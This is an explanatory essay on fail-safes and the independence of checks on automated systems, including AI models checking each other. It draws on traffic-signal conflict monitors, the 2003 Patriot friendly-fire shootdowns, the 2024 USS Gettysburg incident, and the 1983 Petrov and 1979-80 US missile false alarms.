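# Fail-safes for autonomous systems: when an independent check on automated decisions works

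## What a fail-safe is and what makes a check independent

A fail-safe is a device, rule or person that brings a system to a safe state when the system fails. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*, a reference page from the engineers' association, traces the idea to railway signals of the late nineteenth century that showed "stop" whenever a wire broke or a relay failed. Reactors, aircraft, cars and computer programs that act without waiting for a person now have fail-safes too. Some of these fail-safes are people, such as a pilot who can switch off the autopilot or an officer who has to confirm a launch.

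Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when a failure occurs. A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing harm. For a lift, that means standing still with the brakes on. An airliner in flight has no safe state that simple, so an older entry, Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), includes a note that engineers should define the safe conditions for each application.

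Most drivers pass a fail-safe every day at traffic lights. A small computer called the controller decides who has right of way at the junction, and it must never give green to two streams of traffic that cross. *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a leaflet from MARC, a regional council in Kansas City, describes a separate device, the conflict monitor, which overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition and sets every signal flashing. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* prescribes flashing red on all sides. Drivers then stop and take turns, which is slow but tolerably safe. The monitor's job is much easier than the controller's, because it only has to recognise greens that should never occur together.

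A spare controller provides redundancy, which means having more than one component for the same job. If you set two alarm clocks before an early flight, the second helps if the first breaks, but not if both run off the mains and the power goes out overnight. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables several safeguards at once. The IEC notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective, and the University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes. The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the redundant components differently so that one flaw does not defeat them all. For example, one clock could run on the mains and the other on a battery. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives the example of a safety system that acts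 on a pressure limit and also on a temperature limit.

Identical copies of a program do not protect against design mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that copying a program also copies its faults, so an input that makes one copy fail makes every copy fail.

Two numbers describe how well a check performs. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it stops. A smoke alarm that stays silent in one fire out of twenty has a miss rate of 5%. If it goes off on one in ten evenings of ordinary cooking, its false alarm rate is 10%. A more sensitive setting lowers the miss rate but raises the false alarm rate, and people who get too many false alarms may take the battery out.

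### Two ways to lose independence

A low miss rate is not enough if the check tends to miss when the system it guards fails. A check is independent when a failure of that system does not make the check more likely to fail. It can lose this independence in two different ways.

Suppose a writer asks a colleague to proofread a letter. If both learned spelling from the same faulty dictionary, they have a shared blind spot, and the colleague will miss the writer's mistakes even after reading every word with care. A colleague with perfect spelling can still pass the same mistakes through deference, which means accepting another's answer in place of one's own judgement. This happens when the colleague assumes the writer has already checked the letter and signs it without reading. A better dictionary would fix only the shared blind spot.

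Organisation charts are a poor guide to whether a check is independent. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, discusses a verification standard that requires technical, managerial and financial independence between the people who build software and the people who check it. Two firms can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, with the same blind spots. Ghanem therefore treats independence as a property to be measured for each pair of checker and machine, since the same checker may be independent of one machine and closely tied to another.

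### The chance that both are wrong

The measurement rests on a short formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it down for two AI models that judge the same claims, but it holds for any two judges of yes-or-no questions:

P(both wrong) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of cases in which the machine is wrong, and p₂ is the same share for the checker. Their product is the share of cases in which both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The error correlation, ρ (rho), is zero when the errors are independent, positive when the two err on the same cases more often than chance would predict, and negative when they do so less often. Each square root is the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of a variable that equals 1 when there is an error and 0 otherwise. Multiplying ρ by the square roots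 converts the correlation into a share of cases.

If a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and its checker is wrong in 5%, the standard deviations of their errors, √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate p, are 0.3 and about 0.218. Over 1,000 cases the machine makes 100 errors, and the number the checker misses depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between the machine's errors and the checker's.

| The checker's errors | Both wrong, per 1,000 cases | Machine errors caught, of 100 |
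|---|---|---|
| Independent of the machine's (ρ = 0) | 5 (0.5%) | 95 |
| Moderately correlated (ρ = 0.3) | about 25 (2.5%) | about 75 |
| Overlapping as far as possible (ρ ≈ 0.69) | 50 (5%) | 50 |
| Copied from the machine (ρ = 1) | 100 (10%) | 0 |

The ceiling is 5% because two judges cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues call the range between the floor, where the judges' errors are independent, and this ceiling a tenfold variation at fixed accuracy. At the ceiling, ten times as many errors get through as at the floor, although each judge is as accurate as before. These errors go unnoticed because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so the judges appear to agree.

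Copying can push joint failure above the ceiling because it changes p₂ itself. A checker who always accepts the machine's answer is wrong in 10% of cases, regardless of how that person performs when tested alone. If the checker defers in a random half of cases and judges independently in the rest, joint failure is half of 10% plus half of 0.5%, or 5.25%. Shared blind spots alone could raise it to 5% at most.

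By the same formula, a checker who is wrong in 20% of cases, but independently of the machine, lets errors through in 2% of cases, slightly less often than the far more accurate colleague at ρ = 0.3. However, the weaker checker raises about 180 false alarms per 1,000 cases, compared with about 25 for the colleague. The weaker checker also loses the advantage if their errors are even slightly correlated with the machine's, since at ρ = 0.1 they would let errors through in 3.2% of cases.

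### Why errors overlap without any contact

ρ need not be zero when two judges work separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why at NASA, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered a scheme in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a majority vote among the programs decides the output.

Their model starts from a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For each possible input x, let θ(x) (theta) be the share of their programs that would fail on it; later writers call this the difficulty of x. Two programs picked separately from the population both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)², exactly as independence requires. But nobody knows in advance which input will come up, so the figure that matters is the average of θ² over all inputs, each weighted by how often it occurs. That average equals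 the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the squared average. The variance is added to that, and it is never negative. Two pupils who sit an exam in separate rooms will both tend to miss the hardest question, and one pupil missing a question is some evidence that it was hard.

Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with four possible programs and five inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and causes no failures; the other four are rare, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0058 squared, or 0.0000336. The true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. A second program therefore removes only about a third of the failures, whereas with independence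 it would remove nearly all of them.

Eckhardt and Lee prove that programs chosen in this way fail independently only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard, which is rarely true of real tasks. As expected, later experiments with human programmers and with AI models have found correlated errors. Littlewood and colleagues concede that finding θ for a new task would require a great many programs written for it, so the theory explains the overlap but does not predict its size in a given system, which has to be measured.

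In principle, building two channels by different methods can make their failures independent. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, restate a result for such channels, where the cases that are hard for one need not be hard for the other. If every case is equally hard for one channel, the two fail independently, however much difficulty varies for the other. If the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, they fail together less often than independent channels would. This favours checks that work on a different principle from the machine over checks that repeat its task, however separately. The conflict monitor at the junction is plausibly of the first kind, because a traffic pattern that confuses the controller does not make two simultaneous greens any harder to detect.

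### Supervisors who defer and supervisors out of practice

None of this helps if the checker does not judge the case independently. The risk is greatest under supervisory control, where the machine acts by itself and a person watches and may intervene. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss what it does not flag. Experiments have found it in trained professionals, including radiologists. The order of work therefore matters as much as who does the checking. Ghanem concludes that a person who reads the machine's decision before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine, even if the two would otherwise have erred on different cases.

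A supervisor who wants to judge an automatic system's decisions may also have lost the ability to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this happens in process plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the plant also becomes harder to recall without use. Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing at the moment. In manual plants they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but someone who has to take over in a hurry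 does not have it.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard for people. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer was given the job because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for choosing which of its decisions to reject.

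The irony is that supervisors of reliable automation seldom have to step in, so they get little practice, yet the few situations that do require them are abnormal and take more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. A review published about thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

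There is some disagreement about how to keep supervisors in practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training if that isn't possible, though a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She advised against staging extra computer failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Ghanem, however, recommends a similar method, planting test cases for reviewers to find. The two views may be compatible where a planted case tests the reviewer without disturbing the running process, as in document or code review, but this is harder to arrange in a control room.

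### Four questions to ask of a check

A sound judgement can still come too late to prevent damage. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. A system that waits for approval after each step gives a person time to correct it. If a system carries on unless somebody intervenes, it can keep doing damage while the person notices the failure, understands it and chooses a response. Bainbridge saw no role for the operator in failures that develop within seconds. A process that can fail that quickly needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

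A fail-safe device needs upkeep because it may sit idle for years, and a fault in it can stay hidden until an emergency. Testing reveals such faults, but showing that a device is highly reliable takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a protection system must handle about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails no more than once in a thousand demands.

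Four questions follow for any check on an automated system:

1. Does the check have its own evidence, or does it see only what the machine sees?
2. Does it form its own judgement, or does it start from the machine's answer?
3. Can it reach a safe state in the time available?
4. Does anyone test it and, if it is a person, keep that person in practice?

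## The Patriot missile crews who trusted the system, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of US Army Patriot batteries had to judge, sometimes within a minute, whether a computer had identified a threat correctly. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for its operators, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Both times, the soldiers involved believed a missile was coming.

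### What the operators could do in each mode

When the radar detects an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and gives it an identity, such as friend, unknown or hostile. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) list the evidence it uses: the track's location and speed, its electronic emissions, and its answer to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). In IFF, the battery sends a radio challenge and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Operators can also identify tracks by hand. Patriot has two firing modes.

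| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a launch | An operator authorises it | The computer starts it when a track meets set criteria |
| If the operator does nothing | No missile leaves the launcher | A missile leaves the launcher |
| How the operator can prevent a hit | Withhold approval, or abort the missile in flight | Halt the engagement, or abort the missile in flight |

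In automatic mode, a form of supervisory control, an operator who hesitates has in effect agreed to the launch. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators in this mode had few ways to influence the computer's choices other than stopping it.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system built to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war. No friendly aircraft fly there, so Safeguard's designers could tolerate false alarms. Patriot covers lower and more crowded air. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. The Army came home confident in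 the system. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that relying on automatic mode would lead to trouble. The Army went on to cut training and staff the batteries with less experienced crews. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, its guidance had made automatic mode the default.

Holding fire keeps a missile battery from shooting down friendly aircraft, but if the track is a real ballistic missile, it also lets the missile land. A crew in doubt therefore has no fully safe state to fall back on, unlike drivers, who can stop at a flashing red light.

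### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The criteria were very broad, covering missiles from all over the world. The board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

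The battery sent the Tornado an IFF challenge and got no reply. The battery could send and read the encrypted code, Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. A simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, Mode 1, could also have identified the plane, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment.

The operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly, at about 18,000 feet. According to a review on The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed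 from classification to destruction.

The crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had also reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as their instructors had taught them. Their training had covered generic threats and paid little attention to recognising false alarms. The board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed.

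Accounts differ on which mode the battery was in. Scharre says it was semi-automatic, and that an operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the shot, whereas Breaking Defense, a military news site, says it was automatic. The board describes a crew that weighed the decision before launching the missile, which fits Scharre's account better. The crew had a minute to act and saw the same symbol on the screen in either mode.

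The board's findings suggest that the computer's classification, the IFF and the operator did not fail independently, although Scharre counts them as three independent failures. A missing IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying a track as a missile, and the board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then had to judge a symbol that was based partly on the missing reply, and their only cross-check was that same missing reply. A single dead transponder had therefore weakened all three safeguards, making this a common-cause failure. Working links to headquarters might have given the crew some independent evidence.

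IFF also fails dangerously, unlike a railway signal, which a broken wire sets to "stop". A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is as silent as an enemy. The Tornado's ground crew had tested the Mode 4 equipment before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The air force had procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry therefore asked for a live challenge and reply after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

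### The F/A-18 and the second look

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a launch. According to Hawley, the batteries stayed in automatic mode, but the crews put their launchers on standby. The computer kept tracking and selecting targets, and nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference, which Scharre says possibly came from an unusual arrangement of radars in the field. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries under the headquarters were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a ready launcher needed no further order to fire once the computer had a target.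 The first available launcher fired.

The missile was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot interceptor that destroys its target by colliding with it and switches on its own seeker for the final approach. According to Hawley, the seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked onto a nearby F/A-18. Scharre thinks this is possible but treats the question as unresolved. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

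The second look failed because it gave the director no further chance to decide whether to fire. The director needed the launchers to be prepared but still wait for an order to fire. Standby mode did not allow this because, with the batteries in automatic mode, the command that prepared a launcher also released the missile. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Semi-automatic mode would have required separate commands, but Hawley considers it too slow for ballistic missiles.

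The arrangement also provided no new evidence by itself. Even a director who fully understood the switch would have started with the same false track. An Army board later found that there had been enough information to abort the missile after launch, and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to.

After this second shootdown the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Approval would often have come too late against a ballistic missile, so in practice the order took Patriot out of the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, and Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that it would have had to stop.

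### Two of eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas. It counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Scharre reports that Army investigators called this rate unacceptable.

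The same two mistakes look rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights), so Patriots shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. The board estimated that, with some 60 batteries in the field, Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft.

The two figures differ so much because real targets were scarce. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produced a noticeable share of wrong shots. To reduce that share from 18% to 1%, with the same nine enemy missiles, Patriots could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties, a rate some 22 times lower than the actual one. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, but they show how hard it is to make a nearly automatic weapon safe when friendly aircraft far outnumber real targets.

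The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war. It called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, better data links between air defence systems, and a fix for Mode 4, which had performed poorly in exercises long before the war. It also wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

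### People as a brake on repeated errors

Scharre draws a similar conclusion from a more general argument, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a system with many interacting parts, where one failure quickly sets off the next, some accidents will happen however careful the designers are. Testing makes them rarer but cannot rule them out, so the design also has to limit the damage when one occurs. One danger of an autonomous weapon is that it will repeat a mistake whenever the same conditions return, and so will every other weapon of the same type. It could go on firing at friendly forces until it ran out of ammunition.

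When a person has to approve each engagement, one launch does not automatically lead to the next. Scharre compares this safeguard to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. People can also use context that nobody programmed into the machine, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning to be false.

He then applies the argument to Patriot. Human operators did not prevent either shootdown, but they noticed that something was wrong and stopped the system before it could shoot down many more aircraft. The F/A-18 shootdown involved such an odd combination of events that it probably would not have recurred. The Tornado shootdown required only a misclassified track and a silent transponder, which would probably have coincided again over enough flights. Shortly after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American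 F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar.

The events of 2003 support this argument in a limited form. People did end the run of errors, but they were mainly commanders acting over days, and their first measure failed to prevent the second shootdown. Neither crew stopped its own mistaken launch, so the human fail-safe gave some protection only against a third and fourth loss. Such protection is useful for a missile battery, but it would be of little use for a weapon whose first mistake could start a nuclear war. Any estimate of how many aircraft a fully autonomous Patriot would have shot down is also a guess, because nobody has tested it.

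Scharre's argument depends on operators having training that makes them exercise judgement and a culture that expects them to take an active part. He wrote in 2016 that the kind of unwarranted trust seen in 2003 results in "a human in the loop in name only". In a 2017 interview with Breaking Defense, he said that people become complacent because they think there is a person in the loop, but if that person is inattentive, "You have the illusion of human judgment." He was talking about a driver who had died while using Tesla's Autopilot, and the article then applied the phrase to the Patriot crews.

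Human operators can be an illusory fail-safe against a first wrong launch and still be a necessary one against the launches that might follow. An operator has to doubt the track on the screen to stop a wrong launch, so one who defers to the computer will catch none of its errors. Even a very trusting crew can stop later launches, but only after learning that a first aircraft has gone down.

Scharre's example of a better division of labour is C-RAM, a US system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases. Its computer tracks friendly aircraft and marks the space around them as closed to fire. An operator must then confirm that the target is real and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. C-RAM would fire on a friendly aircraft only if both the computer and the operator made an error. The protection is greatest when the operator can check without relying on the same tracking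 data.

### Whether anyone can supervise such a system

After the war, an Army general, Michael Vane, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the Army's study of the question, doubts there is a good answer. Like Bainbridge, he finds that people are bad at long, uneventful watches and at maintaining the awareness they need to step in. He thinks demanding reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

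He regards an automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in practice, and after 35 years he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. He notes that systems such as Patriot had operated for about two decades under a requirement of "positive human control", similar to later US policy on autonomous weapons. Nobody had clearly defined the requirement, and developers were content to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

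He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot. He sets three requirements for using such systems prudently:

1. Users must accept that the system can be wrong. They should build up trust gradually, from experience of the situations in which it is reliable and those in which it needs closer scrutiny.
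2. Operators need real expertise, which comes from long hands-on practice with difficult cases. Before 2003 the Army had relied on rote drills, and these left the crews as helpless in unfamiliar situations as the software.
3. Developers must test the system with skilled users while they can still change the design. In the usual military process, serious evaluation comes near the end, when there is seldom time or money to start again.

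The second requirement seems to conflict with Hawley's view that reliable supervision is too much to ask. The two are compatible if training makes wrong launches less frequent without making the crew a fully reliable check. His observations after 2003 suggest this. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to the decision to fire, and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But it did not lengthen the training by much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews continued to make errors like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no error counts, so it is hard to tell how much the new training helped.

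### The Navy's Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis, the radar and weapons control system on its cruisers and destroyers, is very similar to Patriot, but the Navy staffs it differently and has a different doctrine for using it. Kahn and colleagues match its modes to Patriot's almost one for one, including a mode that fires by itself unless a person intervenes. On an Aegis ship, several sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF may be faulty and tells them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume that the contact is an enemy, so in an emergency the Navy's rule leads to much the same decision as the Army's.

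Relying more on people had already failed once, in the opposite way. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Automation bias cannot explain this, since the passengers would have lived if the crew had relied on the Aegis data.

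In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on its own side's aircraft in the Red Sea, where it was sailing with the carrier Harry S. Truman. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the carrier's group had just shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. The Gettysburg then launched missiles at two F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier. One missile hit the first jet just after the crew had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet.

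The Navy's investigators found a long chain of faults, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's team believed that Link 16 and IFF were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had marked the two jets as "unknown". After the first launch, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire. The strongest part of the case for keeping people in the loop is that they can stop repeated errors, but here they acted too late to prevent the second launch, which followed the first by about a minute.

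IFF was again the weak point. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the accident, explains that Aegis automatically sends an encrypted challenge before any launch and will not fire at a target that answers correctly. This interlock blocks the launch only when the reply gets through. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed intermittently in several ways during the voyage, and the sailors on duty did not know that it was failing that night. The Navy later found that the underlying software problem also affected other types of ship. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident.

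Equipment only partly explained the accident. The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to shoot "was wrong when measured against the totality of information available". In the previous 45 days, the cruiser had spent only seven with the rest of the group, and its officers had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they think a decision is wrong. The Navy relieved the captain and began 15 training initiatives.

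The case weakens the claim that training and doctrine are enough. Navy doctrine gave the decision to people and warned them about IFF, but they still fired on friendly aircraft when their instruments failed without their knowledge. Better training can reduce deference, but it cannot restore an IFF reply that the equipment has lost. The case does not show that the Army's approach was just as good. More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in the same long campaign, and a fair comparison would count the times crews correctly held their fire as well as their mistakes.

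Friendly fire has continued since then, but neither of the accounts cited here of two incidents in 2026 describes an automatic launch. On 2 March, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter is suspected. On 4 December, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East, which the military attributed to "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*).

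## The Soviet missile alarm of 1983 and warnings from two kinds of sensor

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the usual counterexample to the Patriot crews, because he doubted a machine that reported an attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, called Oko. A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system falsely reported one American missile, then another, and eventually five.

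*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the alarm to sunlight. The satellites viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that light reflected from clouds would pass through more of the atmosphere, which was meant to screen it out. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up. High clouds probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, which registered it as rocket exhaust. According to RFE/RL, a program that should have filtered out such reflections failed.

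### What Petrov knew, and when

Petrov's centre had to validate any satellite warning and forward it to the main early-warning command centre. Accounts of what he did differ. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. Forden's paper with Podvig and Postol notes that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled its officers calling him for more information. This second account is more likely, and it would mean that Petrov could not have withheld the alert and that his contribution was to report it as false.

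Stanislav Petrov had two reasons to doubt such an alarm before the siren sounded. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He also knew the warning system well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department responsible for its algorithms. He spent most of his time fine-tuning the software, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

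Ground radar data probably came too late to influence Petrov. Soviet radars could detect a warhead only after it rose above the horizon, which left about 15 minutes of warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. Radar would therefore have detected a real missile about 15 minutes after the satellites did, and Forden estimates that the whole alarm lasted less than ten minutes. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) reports that the radars showed nothing, but not whether Petrov knew this when he made his report. According to Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022), he could relax only after the missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes later.

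Petrov's expectation of what a first strike would look like was independent of the fault in the satellite system, which came from sunlight reflecting off clouds. But it protected only against false alarms that looked implausible. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent missiles. The same reasoning would also have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

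### How much depended on him

Nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack. At least three more levels of command stood between his centre and a decision to launch. Soviet forces were organised mainly to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so the leadership would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Forden and colleagues are less sure, and call the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

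According to Sweeney, Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported the attack as real. If he was right, the protection came from the chance that he was on duty, not from the system's design. The case is also a single success, known largely through interviews years later, so it cannot show how often an officer in his position would judge correctly.

The Soviet military first praised Petrov and later reprimanded him over paperwork. The year after the alarm, it apparently began keeping a satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one satellite would always have a view free of reflections. This gave the system different viewing angles, although both satellites still detected infrared light.

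### Infrared light and radar echoes

The American warning system already had a stronger form of diversity. Its satellites detect the infrared light of a burning rocket motor, while ground radars track the missile itself. In their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this "dual phenomenology" and describe it as a critical cross-check on ambiguous data.

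The two methods have different weaknesses. A sunlit cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it does not return the radar echo of a warhead. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes a false alarm from radar in 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The moon does not look like a rocket plume in infrared, but the United States did not yet have infrared warning satellites.

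Satellite warnings need a cross-check because satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also react to harmless events. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,850 first-level conference calls, most of them routine, and only 147 concerned a possible threat to North America. Four alarms reached the next level, the threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which includes the president.

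### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, was the centre of the system. It analysed the sensor data and sent its results to three other command posts, including that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The best-documented errors of the period had different causes.

| Date | What the warning showed | What had gone wrong | What exposed the error |
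|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon | A radar had picked up a rocket body falling from orbit | No second radar confirmed it, and the time of impact was passing |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack by 1,400 missiles | Simulated data had entered the live system | The satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, later 2,020 | A faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s in NORAD's messages | The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern, and the command posts' screens disagreed |
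| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | The same chip failed again | The sensors had detected nothing |

William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, was on the conference call in October. Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes how NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered alerting the president's closest advisers but did not, because there was no second radar track. Requiring a second radar track was a weaker check than requiring two kinds of sensor, because another radar viewing the same object might have made the same mistake.

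The November alarm was the most convincing, because it showed the kind of attack the officers had been trained to expect. Petrov's argument about five missiles would not have shown that it was false. At least ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. According to Forden, officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars within minutes and found no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time from the first test data to NORAD's verdict at eight minutes.

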